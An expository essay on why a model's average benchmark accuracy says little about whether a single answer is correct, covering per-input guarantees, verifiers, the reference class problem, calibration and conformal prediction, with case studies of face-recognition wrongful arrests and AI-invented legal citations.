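# Average accuracy and correctness on a single input

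## What average accuracy measures and what a guarantee for one input would say

The accuracy of a machine learning model is the proportion of inputs on which its output is correct. Developers estimate it by running the model on a benchmark, a collection of questions with known answers, and counting how many it answers correctly. The result describes the model's performance across many questions, but a user usually has to decide whether to rely on a single output, for a question whose answer they do not know.

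*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who is studying for an algebra exam and asks a language model a question he cannot solve. The model answers 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but should he believe this answer? *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) describes the same problem with more at stake. A judge has to grant or refuse bail to a defendant whom a model has predicted to be high risk, and may have to give reasons for setting that prediction aside.

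### Definitions

The ground truth is the function G that fixes the correct output G(x) for each input x. (Some questions have several correct outputs, or none. A relation between inputs and outputs then takes the place of the function.) The model F can give different outputs to the same input on different runs, because language models choose their words partly at random. The input distribution, μ, is the set of probabilities with which inputs come up when someone measures accuracy. Average accuracy is then

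average accuracy = Pr( F(x) = G(x) ), over the draw of x from μ and the model's sampling.

Now fix a single x. The per-input error rate is

e(x) = Pr( F(x) ≠ G(x) ), over the model's sampling alone.

The average error, which is one minus the average accuracy, is the mean of e(x) over μ. A per-input guarantee is a bound on error that holds for every fixed input, whatever distribution it came from:

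for every x, Pr( F(x) ≠ G(x) ) ≤ ε, over the model's sampling.

The guarantee places "for every input" outside the probability, so the bound holds for any x, even one chosen by an opponent who has studied the model and wants it to fail. Average accuracy treats the input as one of the random quantities inside the probability, so inputs on which the model does well make up for inputs on which it does badly.

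A per-input guarantee with ε = 0.1 implies at least 90% average accuracy on every input distribution. But an average error of 10% implies very little about a single input x. If x has probability μ(x), the average implies only that e(x) is at most 0.1/μ(x), which doesn't restrict e(x) unless x makes up more than a tenth of all queries.

### One average, different models

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions, 900 routine and 100 unusual. A model is right 98% of the time on each routine question and 18% of the time on each unusual one. The expected number of correct answers is 882 + 18 = 900, so the average accuracy is 90%, but no single question has a 10% error rate. The error rate on Bob's question is 2% if it is routine and 82% if it is unusual.

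A second model could be right 90% of the time on each of the 1,000 questions and have the same average. The two models differ in how much their scores vary between questions and how much they vary within a question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these using the law of total variance. If each answer scores 1 when correct and 0 when not, the total variance of the score is the variance between questions (how much the model's accuracy changes from one question to another) plus the average variance within a question (how much the score changes from run to run on the same question). Both models have a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For the first model, 0.0576 of this is between questions and 0.0324 is within them, while for the second, all of it is within questions.

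Models can have the same average accuracy on two real benchmarks but vary in different ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates variation between runs on the same question from variation between questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives an example in which a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, word problems about small tables and judgements on whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models were more consistent from run to run on any one table problem, but their results differed more between questions.

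The 900/100 split is invented, but its shape is plausible. Wang found that models' accuracies on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average accuracy. For a good model, most questions have an accuracy near 1, a few are near 0 and not many fall in between. With p = 0.9, the model would get about 8% of questions wrong at least half the time. Wang fitted the distribution to pooled answers from models with similar accuracy, so it may describe any single model less well.

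A model can also start failing on one input while its average accuracy barely changes. Suppose a developer alters the model so that its error rate on one input x rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes. The average accuracy falls by μ(x), the probability of that input. For a question that comes up once in a million, 90% becomes 89.9999%. The benchmark most likely does not contain the question, in which case the measured score does not change. Even if the question is one of 1,000 on the benchmark, the score falls by a tenth of a percentage point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger population, which gives a score s on n questions a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 90% on 1,000 questions, this is about 0.95 percentage points, more than nine times the change.

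A higher average does not imply a better answer to a given question. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) found that as the overall accuracy of image classifiers rose, their accuracy on some individual images fell. They collected 1,000 such images into a test set on which accuracy dropped by nearly 20% as ordinary test accuracy improved by 20%. Because they chose the images for this property, and ambiguous labels explain some of the reversals, the result shows that the effect exists but not how often a user would encounter it.

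### What does follow from a 90% average

The average does limit how many bad inputs there can be. Let q be the share of inputs, weighted by μ, on which the error rate is at least t. Those inputs alone contribute at least q × t to the average error, and the remaining inputs cannot contribute less than zero. With an average error of 10%, q × t is therefore at most 0.1, and

q ≤ 0.1 / t.

If a model's average accuracy is 90%, Markov's inequality implies that it can have an error rate of 50% or more on at most 20% of inputs. This limit can be reached. For example, a model that is wrong half the time on 200 of 1,000 questions and never wrong on the other 800 averages exactly 90%. By the same inequality, the model can be wrong every time on at most 10% of inputs.

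The derivation doesn't show which inputs are bad. The model could fail half the time on any set of questions whose total probability is 20% or less, and Bob's question could be in that set.

Amit and colleagues are right that average correctness gives no guarantee about a particular input and output. The average can still be informative about a single output, although people sometimes claim otherwise. If Bob's question is a random draw from the input distribution, and he knows nothing else that bears on it, then 90% is the correct probability that 42 is the answer. By the bound above, there is also at most a one in five chance that the model fails on his question half the time or more.

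Both conditions can easily fail. Bob asks the model only the questions he cannot solve, so they are not a random sample. Suppose he can solve 800 of the 900 routine questions himself and none of the 100 unusual ones. He then asks the model the remaining 100 routine questions and the 100 unusual ones, and it gets 98 + 18 = 116 of the 200 right. For Bob the model is 58% accurate, even though its benchmark score of 90% is correct. The second condition fails as soon as he notices something relevant about his question. If he can see that it is one of the unusual ones, the figure to use is 18%. Shahbazi and Asudeh raise a related problem for the judge. A model's average performance holds for the distribution that its data represent, and a defendant unlike anyone in the data may fall outside that distribution.

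Even without these problems, a smaller gap remains. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, performance across the wider set of similar questions. Bob's question is presumably not on the benchmark, so he needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error because it has to account for the choice of questions.

### Which randomness a probability refers to

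A figure such as "90% accurate" or "95% coverage" is a probability, and it is easy to misread without knowing what is random. One source of randomness is the draw of the input, which has already happened for Bob because he has his question. Another is the model's sampling, which happens again on every run.

A third source of randomness is the calibration data, a set of labelled examples kept separate for this purpose. Conformal prediction, for example, uses them to return a set of possible answers instead of one, and aims for a chosen coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer. It scores how badly each candidate answer fits the input and keeps those that score no higher than a cut-off, which is a high quantile of the true answers' scores in the calibration data. A coverage of 95% is a probability over the draw of both the calibration data and the new input. Coverage that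 held separately for each kind of input would be a stronger property. The last source is the random choices that a verifier, a program that checks the answer, may make.

Asking the model again redraws only its own sampling. The question stays the same, and so do the calibration data, and no verifier has run. Even for the model's sampling the benefit is conditional. The usual way to use repeated answers is to take the most common one. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof that a vote over K independent answers returns the model's most frequent answer with probability at least

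1 − (m − 1) × exp(−K γ² / 2),

where m is the number of answers the model could give and γ is the lead, in probability, of the most frequent answer over the runner-up. As K grows the vote settles on the most frequent answer, and it is right only if that answer is right.

In the example of the 1,000 questions, suppose that on each unusual question the model's wrong answers are nearly all the same. A large vote then raises accuracy on the routine questions from 98% to almost 100% and lowers it on the unusual ones from 18% to almost zero, so the average stays at 90%. If instead the wrong answers scatter, so that no single one comes up as often as the right one, the vote raises accuracy on the unusual questions too. Bob cannot tell from the average which case he is in.

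Voting among a model's answers can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small language models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The largest loss on a single question was 47 points, while a few questions gained 66 or more. These are weak models on hard multiple-choice questions, and the second did barely better than guessing. The right answer would presumably be a stronger model's most common answer far more often, but voting can still fail when accuracy is higher. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), majority votes over 16 responses were right 78.4% of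 the time across three models. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so in the rest no way of choosing among them would have helped.

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 18% of the time, a majority vote of three runs is right 8.6% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 1.2% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports this pattern for a language model that judged whether pieces of work met stated criteria. The model was usually wrong on a fifth of the criteria, and its accuracy on those fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The 0% is partly an artefact, because the same nine runs determined which criteria were in this group.

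Ten identical answers to the same question are thus evidence that the model has a settled answer, but that answer may be wrong. On the questions where Bahuguna's two models each gave their most consistent answers, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other. Turning off the randomness does not help either. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a model's accuracy is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. If the model always gives its likelier answer, it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half, so its average accuracy stays at 50%. *Brittlebench* (2026) counts the wording of a question as a separate source of variation. Here, a reworded question is a new input with its own error rate, which may be higher or lower.

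### Verifiers and what they guarantee

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects one pair of input and output. Amit and colleagues take their definition from the theory of interactive proofs, in which an untrusted party, the prover, tries to convince an efficient verifier by answering its questions. In the simplest case, the prover only supplies a certificate, which is extra data that lets the verifier confirm the answer with little computation. If the answer is "391 is not prime", the number 17 is a certificate. The verifier divides, finds that 391 = 17 × 23, and accepts, regardless of who found the 17 or how.

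A useful verifier has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that there is an honest prover that, for every input x, convinces the verifier of the correct answer G(x) with certainty. Soundness means that for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts the wrong answer with probability at most s, called the soundness error. In the division example s is zero, because no prover can supply a nontrivial factor of a prime.

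Here "for every input" is again outside the probability, so whatever question Bob asks, the chance that the model gives a wrong answer and the verifier accepts it is at most s. The probability that an accepted answer is wrong can still be greater than s. Suppose the model is right 18% of the time on one of the unusual questions and can always support its correct answers, and the verifier has a soundness error of 1%. In 10,000 runs, the verifier accepts on average 1,800 correct answers and at most 82 of the 8,200 wrong ones, so up to 4.4% of accepted answers are wrong. If the model is never right on that question, every accepted answer is wrong, though there will be few of them. The remedy is a smaller s, and here repetition does work. If Bob runs the verifier twice on the same answer, with fresh coin flips, and requires both runs to accept, the soundness error falls from 1% to 0.01%.

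Completeness guarantees that some prover can support the correct answer, but Bob's model may not be that prover. A rejection can therefore mean either that 42 is wrong or that the model was right but could not prove it. How often a model convinces the verifier is also an average over the input distribution, even if developers trained the model to prove its answers.

| Statement | Holds for every | Probability is over |
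|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | no fixed input | the draw of the input and the model's sampling |
| Coverage of a prediction set | no fixed input | the draw of the calibration data and of the input |
| Per-input guarantee on a model's error | input | the model's sampling |
| Completeness of a verifier | input, with its correct answer and an honest prover | the verifier's coin flips |
| Soundness of a verifier | input, wrong answer and prover | the verifier's coin flips, and the prover's if it uses any |

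## Deciding whether an average is enough for the use at hand

Whether average accuracy is enough depends on how much confidence it gives a user in a particular answer, and on what happens if that answer is wrong. Checking an answer takes time or money, and for some uses the check is not worth it because the average is all the user needs to make the decision. In other uses, a single wrong output can cause someone to lose a job or a court case, or to spend months in jail.

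### When 90% accuracy justifies 90% confidence

Bob can take the benchmark's 90% as his confidence in an answer only if he knows nothing else that bears on his question. In practice he always knows something else, such as that the question is about algebra, has a long statement, and comes from an old exam paper. The model's accuracy may be different on algebra questions, long questions, and old exam questions, so he has to decide which figure to use.

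Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that do not define probabilities as frequencies. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, adapt his definition. Applied to a model's answers, the problem arises when an input belongs to two groups S and T, neither of which contains the other, and

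Pr( correct | input in S ) ≠ Pr( correct | input in T ).

If group S were part of group T, Bob could use the accuracy on S, given enough data. When the groups only overlap, he needs the accuracy on the overlap, which may contain few examples or none. If he only accepts data from questions exactly like his own, he will have no data.

Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with an example from the philosophy of law. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only 10 of them paid. Ten of those attending were Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only person who is both. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if one treats him as an attendee, 10% as a Boy Scout and 33% as a Canadian. (These particular counts do settle the matter when combined. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer was both, and that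 must be Alfred. Averages for overlapping groups rarely fit together so neatly.)

The problem is common in medicine. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid methods of predicting a patient's outcome can give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors.

### The dispute over individual risk

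Courts and psychiatrists use statistical scores to judge whether a particular offender will be violent again, and they have argued for years about what a group's rate of reoffending implies about one member of the group. One such score, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. In the data at the centre of the argument, 116 offenders fell into category 5, and 41 of them (35%) committed another violent act.

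Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that it implies very little. They used Wilson's formula for a 95% confidence interval, which for a proportion p observed in n people runs between the two values of

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), where z = 1.96.

For a proportion of p = 0.35 in a group of n = 116 people, the interval is 27% to 44%. To get a margin of error for one person, they kept p at 0.35 and set n to 1, which gave 3% to 91%. They concluded that for individuals the scores, which courts use to decide whether to lock people up, were "virtually meaningless". The intuition is reasonable, because a group's behaviour can be predictable when its members' behaviour is not. They compared this to a card game in which the player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and wins otherwise. Over 10,000 deals the player can be confident of winning between 74% and 76% of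 the time, but for a single deal their method gives an interval of 12% to 99%.

The card game also shows what is wrong with the method. The deck is known, so the probability of winning a single deal is exactly 75%. The player is uncertain about the outcome but not about the probability, so the interval has no uncertainty to describe.

Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, set out the statistical objections. Wilson's formula needs the proportion of reoffenders in a real sample, and in a sample of one person that proportion can only be 0 or 1, not 0.35. The formula is also an approximation that fails when n is very small. If the true risk is 20%, a "95%" interval calculated from one real observation contains it only 80% of the time. Most importantly, an interval calculated from category 5 offenders estimates the rate in category 5,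 whatever value of n is used.

They also show that such data contain no information about how risk varies between people in the same category. If 60% of a population reoffends, everyone may have a 60% risk, or 60% of people may be certain to reoffend and the other 40% certain not to. In either case, if a researcher picks two people at random, the probability is 0.36 that both reoffend, 0.48 that exactly one does, and 0.16 that neither does. With one outcome per person, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations. Repeated observations of the same people could, because anyone whose outcome was certain would have the same result every time.

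A benchmark that runs each question once also cannot show whether a model's errors are spread over all the questions or concentrated on a few. A developer, unlike a court, can easily run every question several times.

Imrey and Dawid distinguish an individualized risk, which is the rate in a group of people with shared characteristics, from an individual risk, which would be specific to one person. The scores provide individualized risks. Imrey and Dawid argue that these can be very useful, because if courts can distinguish high-risk from low-risk groups and act accordingly, there will be less violence, even if nobody can tell which detentions prevented it. They take no position on whether courts should use the scores and mention several other reasons for doubt: a score may build in past discrimination, two scores may classify the same person differently, and a score developed in one community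 may not work in another.

Imrey and Dawid are right about the statistics, but Hart, Michie and Cooke's practical concern does not depend on how wide the confidence intervals are. Even if 35% is exactly right, most people in category 5 will not reoffend, and anyone in that majority who is detained because of the score suffers the full harm of the mistake.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) examines whether a person has one correct risk. Suppose Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are defensible, and they will usually differ. Adding more detail about Karl does not guarantee a single figure, because eventually he is the only person who fits the description.

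Dawid then tries starting from the forecasts instead. Nobody can observe the true probability of rain tomorrow, but if a forecaster says 30% on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. A stricter test makes the same comparison on any set of days that someone could pick out using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test of this kind, their forecasts must converge. The information therefore determines the correct probability, but only in the long run, and no forecasting system is guaranteed to pass every test. More information changes the correct probability. On days when a basic forecast says 40%, better-informed forecasts will be higher on some and lower on others, averaging 40%.

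Dawid keeps the idea of individual risk but treats it as relative to what the forecaster knows. He thinks anyone who quotes a risk should explain what they mean by it. On this view, 90% and 18% can both be correct figures for Bob's question, depending on whether Bob can see that it is unusual, and Bob should use all the information he has.

The reference class problem is less serious for an organisation that makes many predictions than for a person who receives one. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted. Suppose it has two models whose average predictions for the same group of 1,000 patients are 20% and 60%. The hospital can wait and count how many return. If 580 do, the first model is clearly wrong about this group and the hospital can correct it. For this reason, two models cannot remain equally well supported while disagreeing widely about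 a large share of patients. But if the models disagree about just one patient, a single outcome is not enough to show which model is wrong.

### Whether a justified probability is enough to act on

Even if Bob is entitled to 90% confidence, that may not be enough for what he wants to do. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a reliable model can justify a belief without providing knowledge, and that people need knowledge before they stop investigating and act. He uses a standard example in which a bus causes a crash and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that one company runs 80% of the city's buses. Most people would not hold the company liable on that evidence, because the figure has no direct connection to the crash.

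A model can be accurate for similarly indirect reasons. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always gives a negative result is 98% accurate, but its result gives a patient no information. Vandenburgh also discusses a model that appeared to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays but had partly learned to recognise which of two datasets an image came from, for example by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders.

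Some philosophers, called computational reliabilists, hold that a model deserves trust if it is right often enough in the setting where people use it, whatever features it relies on. This seems correct for many commercial uses. Insurers, for example, set premiums from group statistics without knowing which customers will crash. Vandenburgh's standard is more plausible for decisions to punish or detain someone, because that person can reasonably ask for evidence about themselves.

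*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) suggests a more practical standard, which is that to trust that a model is correct, a user needs to be able to distinguish the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right only half the time overall, but a loan officer can see that it is nearly always right about salaried applicants and nearly always wrong about the self-employed. She can then use it for salaried applicants. A model with 90% average accuracy and no visible pattern to its errors would be harder to use safely for a single important decision.

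### What happens if the answer is wrong

Let q be the probability of an error, L the loss that an error causes, c the cost of a check and d the share of errors that the check catches. If losses can simply be added up, the check is worthwhile when

c < q × d × L.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages a day and uses a model to send each one to the right department. The model is right 90% of the time, and each message sent to the wrong department costs $2 in staff time and delay, so the company loses about $2,000 a day. Having a person check every message would prevent those losses but cost $0.50 per message, or $5,000 a day, so the company should not do it. If errors are independent, the number of misdirected messages has a standard deviation of 30, so on most days the loss is within about $120 of $2,000. The company can make this decision from the average accuracy, without knowing which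 messages were misdirected.

Average accuracy is sufficient here because the company bears all the losses, which even out over many messages. Tomorrow's messages will also resemble the ones in the test, and employees who receive the wrong message will notice and forward it. But if a message reports a gas leak and an error would cause a $100,000 loss, a 10% error rate makes the expected loss on that message $10,000, so a $0.50 check is worth it. That loss also falls on the customer. In the formula, a dollar the customer loses counts the same as a dollar the company saves, but the customer gets none of the savings. So when individuals bear the losses from errors, a favourable expected value isn't enough to justify skipping the check.

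How quickly someone notices an error affects L. A programmer who runs generated code and sees it crash has lost a few seconds. If the code runs but calculates the wrong tax, the loss grows until someone notices. Some losses, such as a payment to a fraudster, may be impossible to recover even if someone notices the same day.

The value of q depends on who chooses the input. Suppose a bank's model detects 99% of forged documents in tests. A forger who submits one ordinary forgery has a 1% chance of success. If he can submit 300 different versions, each with an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If he then submits only the version that worked, the model detects none of his forgeries, although its test score is still 99%. The Markov bound on the share of bad inputs doesn't protect the bank, because he isn't choosing at random. Robustness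 certificates, which limit the effect of small changes to an input, would rule out only some of his options, and allowing the model to abstain helps only if it abstains on the forgeries that would otherwise succeed. A per-input guarantee would hold however he chose his inputs.

### Errors over many steps

Many tasks consist of steps that depend on one another, and an average for a single step can give a misleading impression of the whole. If a task has 100 steps, each succeeds with probability 0.99 independently of the others, and any failure ruins the result, the probability of success is

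0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps correctly, a model needs to be about 99.9% accurate on each step.

Independence is a strong assumption. A model that fails at every step in 1% of tasks and at none in the rest is 99% reliable per step and completes 99% of tasks. A model that fails at exactly one step in every 100-step task, with the step varying between tasks, is also 99% reliable per step but never completes a task. So without knowing how failures are distributed, we can conclude only that the success rate is between 0% and 99%.

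The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. If a check after each step catches nine out of ten errors and someone fixes them before the next step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the probability of completing all 100 steps correctly rises to about 90%. If the only check comes at the end and catches the same share of failures, the user would learn that the work was wrong but would still have to redo most of it.

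### Arrests after a face recognition match

Police use face recognition software to search a database for people who resemble someone in a photo or video. The false match rate is the probability that the software declares a match between photos of two different people. Suppose it is one in a million, and the police search a database of 10 million faces that does not include the culprit. The expected number of false matches is

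10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

The software is right in 99.9999% of these comparisons, yet every match it returns is an innocent person. If the culprit is in the database and the search returns him along with ten innocent people, each of the 11 has about a 9% chance of being the culprit before the police consider any other evidence. Actual rates depend on the quality of the image and on how similar the software requires two faces to be. Databases of this size do exist. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, citing Wired, describes a Florida system that at its peak in 2021 gave more than 260 agencies access to tens of millions of photos.

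The search also selects the innocent people who look most like the culprit. An officer or witness who compares the two faces is therefore likely to accept the match, which adds less evidence than it seems to.

Robert Williams, who lives near Detroit, was one of the people selected in this way. In 2018 a security camera recorded a man in a Shinola watch store, and the software flagged Williams's driver's licence photo as a likely match. "Likely match" described how similar the two photos were, not how often such a search finds the right person. Police wrongly accused Williams of shoplifting. He sued, and the city agreed to pay him $300,000, according to Gander Newsroom's *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* (2024). *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) page on the case, notes that the city had no policy on police use of the technology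 at the time.

Under the settlement of June 2024, Detroit police must have independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before making an arrest. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the other terms. Police may not arrest someone based on a face recognition match followed directly by a photo lineup, or hold a lineup based on a match alone. The city must train officers in the risks and audit the cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years. The lineup rule addresses the selection problem, since a witness who picks out a lookalike repeats the software's mistake. The consequences of that mistake can be serious even without a trial. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer quoted in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of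 theft*, said that people charged after a scan and a lineup often face significant pressure to plead guilty.

Police in Reno relied on something that looked more like an accuracy figure. A casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned, reportedly with "100 percent certainty". Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* recounts that Killinger was carrying a driver's licence with his photo and a different name from the banned man's. The officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the motor vehicles department, and a sergeant advised an arrest so that fingerprints could confirm who he was. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. The licence and the fingerprints were both good checks, but police dismissed the first and planned to use the second only after arresting him.

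In newer cases too, ordinary police work would probably have exposed the error:

- Angela Lipps spent almost six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota. She was living about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, and her complaint, reported in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that the detective never corroborated the match. The complaint also alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing supported it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. She has a neck tattoo that the suspect in the footage did not have.
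- Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had approached a child. His complaint alleges that the investigator ignored a report that the suspect was a regular customer, as Common Dreams reports.
- Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in Kentucky for check fraud, showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. Prosecutors then dropped the charges.

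The clearest legal statement so far comes from Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, and ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. The rule as quoted contains no accuracy threshold but, like Vandenburgh's argument, requires evidence about the individual.

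According to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy, at least 16 wrongful arrests are known to have followed a match in the United States. This count cannot be converted into an error rate, because nobody has counted the arrests that followed correct matches, and some wrongful arrests presumably never come to light. The software can still be useful for generating leads. If officers treat each match as one possibility among several and look for other evidence, most false matches waste some of their time, but the error becomes serious when the match is the reason for the arrest.

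### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers using chatbots have repeatedly cited nonexistent cases in court filings. In an early example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had supplied was real. ChatGPT said it was, but this was not an independent check because the answer came from the same model. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

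Such filings became common in 2025. In June, the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. In September, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and filed the result without reading it. By the end of the year, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 decisions worldwide that involved invented material.

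ChatGPT displays a general warning that it can make mistakes, but the warning doesn't include an accuracy figure for legal citations. Even a very high figure would not have been enough for a lawyer, whose opponent has every reason to look for a wrong citation. If each citation were correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a filing with 45 citations would be free of errors only 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 64% of the time.

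Simple checks would have caught these errors. A lawyer can look up each citation in a legal database in a few minutes to see whether the case exists. Searching the judgment for the quoted words would have exposed the quotations in *Noland*. Neither check shows whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument, so someone still has to read the judgment.

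## Estimating reliability for inputs like the one at hand

If Bob can't quickly check the answer 42, he can look for a more relevant figure than the model's overall accuracy, such as its accuracy on questions similar to his. Any such figure is still an average, and it is less precise because it is based on fewer inputs.

### Accuracy by subgroup

For a group S of inputs, the subgroup accuracy is

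Pr( F(x) = G(x) | x in S ),

over the draw of x from the part of the input distribution that falls in S and the model's sampling. In the example of the 1,000 questions, these are the 98% for routine questions and the 18% for unusual ones, which help Bob only if he can tell which kind he has.

Estimates from smaller groups are less certain. For an accuracy of 90%, the standard error rises from about 1 percentage point with 1,000 test questions to 3 points with 100 and 9.5 points with 10. Even ten correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy of 74%, because a model with that accuracy would get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

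Narrow groups also tend to have too little data. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics have about a million combinations, most of which would contain no test questions. The developer therefore has to use broader groups, and Bob's question will usually belong to several with different accuracies, which is the reference class problem again.

### Calibration and multicalibration

Calibration groups inputs by the model's own confidence. As with the rain forecasts described earlier, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For every confidence level v,

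Pr( correct | the model's confidence is v ) = v.

Calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. A model that reported 90% confidence on all 1,000 questions would be perfectly calibrated, even though it is much less accurate on the unusual ones.

Calibration can also fail within a group while holding overall. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 400 algebra questions and 400 geometry questions, and gets 90% of the algebra and 70% of the geometry right. Overall, 80% of its answers are right, but the model is underconfident in algebra and overconfident in geometry.

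Multicalibration is a stronger condition that rules this out. The developer lists some groups, which may overlap, and requires that for every group S on the list and every level v,

| Pr( correct | x in S and confidence v ) − v | ≤ a small tolerance.

A simple algorithm achieves this by repeatedly finding a group and confidence level where the gap is too large and changing the confidence on those inputs to the observed accuracy. If those inputs make up a share w of the total and the gap is g, the correction lowers the average squared error of the confidences by w × g². Correcting the algebra questions (40% of the 1,000, with a gap of 0.1) lowers it by 0.004. The squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

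This partly addresses the reference class problem. Bob gets one confidence figure, and it is right on average within every listed group that contains his question. But this requires more data than subgroup accuracy does. If a group makes up 2% of 10,000 labelled examples and the model uses ten confidence levels equally often, the group has only 20 examples at each level. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points.

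### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the simplest way to build the prediction sets described earlier, which contain the true answer with a chosen probability. It has five steps:

1. Set aside n examples with known answers that played no part in training. These are the calibration data (a different use of the word from the one above).
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly, such as one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
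3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n examples and sort the results.
4. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and 1 − α is the target coverage. If k is greater than n, the threshold is infinite.
5. For a new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.83. The set then contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 17%. If Bob's question has four options with probabilities of 55%, 24%, 15% and 6%, he gets the first two. If one option has 97%, he gets only that one.

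The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this. Suppose no two scores are equal. The score of the new example's true answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. The true answer is in the set exactly when its score is below the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when at most 89 calibration scores are below it, which means its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly 90/100. In general it is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only increase it.

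The proof does not require a good model, so a poor model gets the same coverage, but with larger sets. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, show that any procedure that guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction. They treat conformal prediction as a statistical test that tries each possible answer for the new input and rejects those that would make the new example stand out from the rest.

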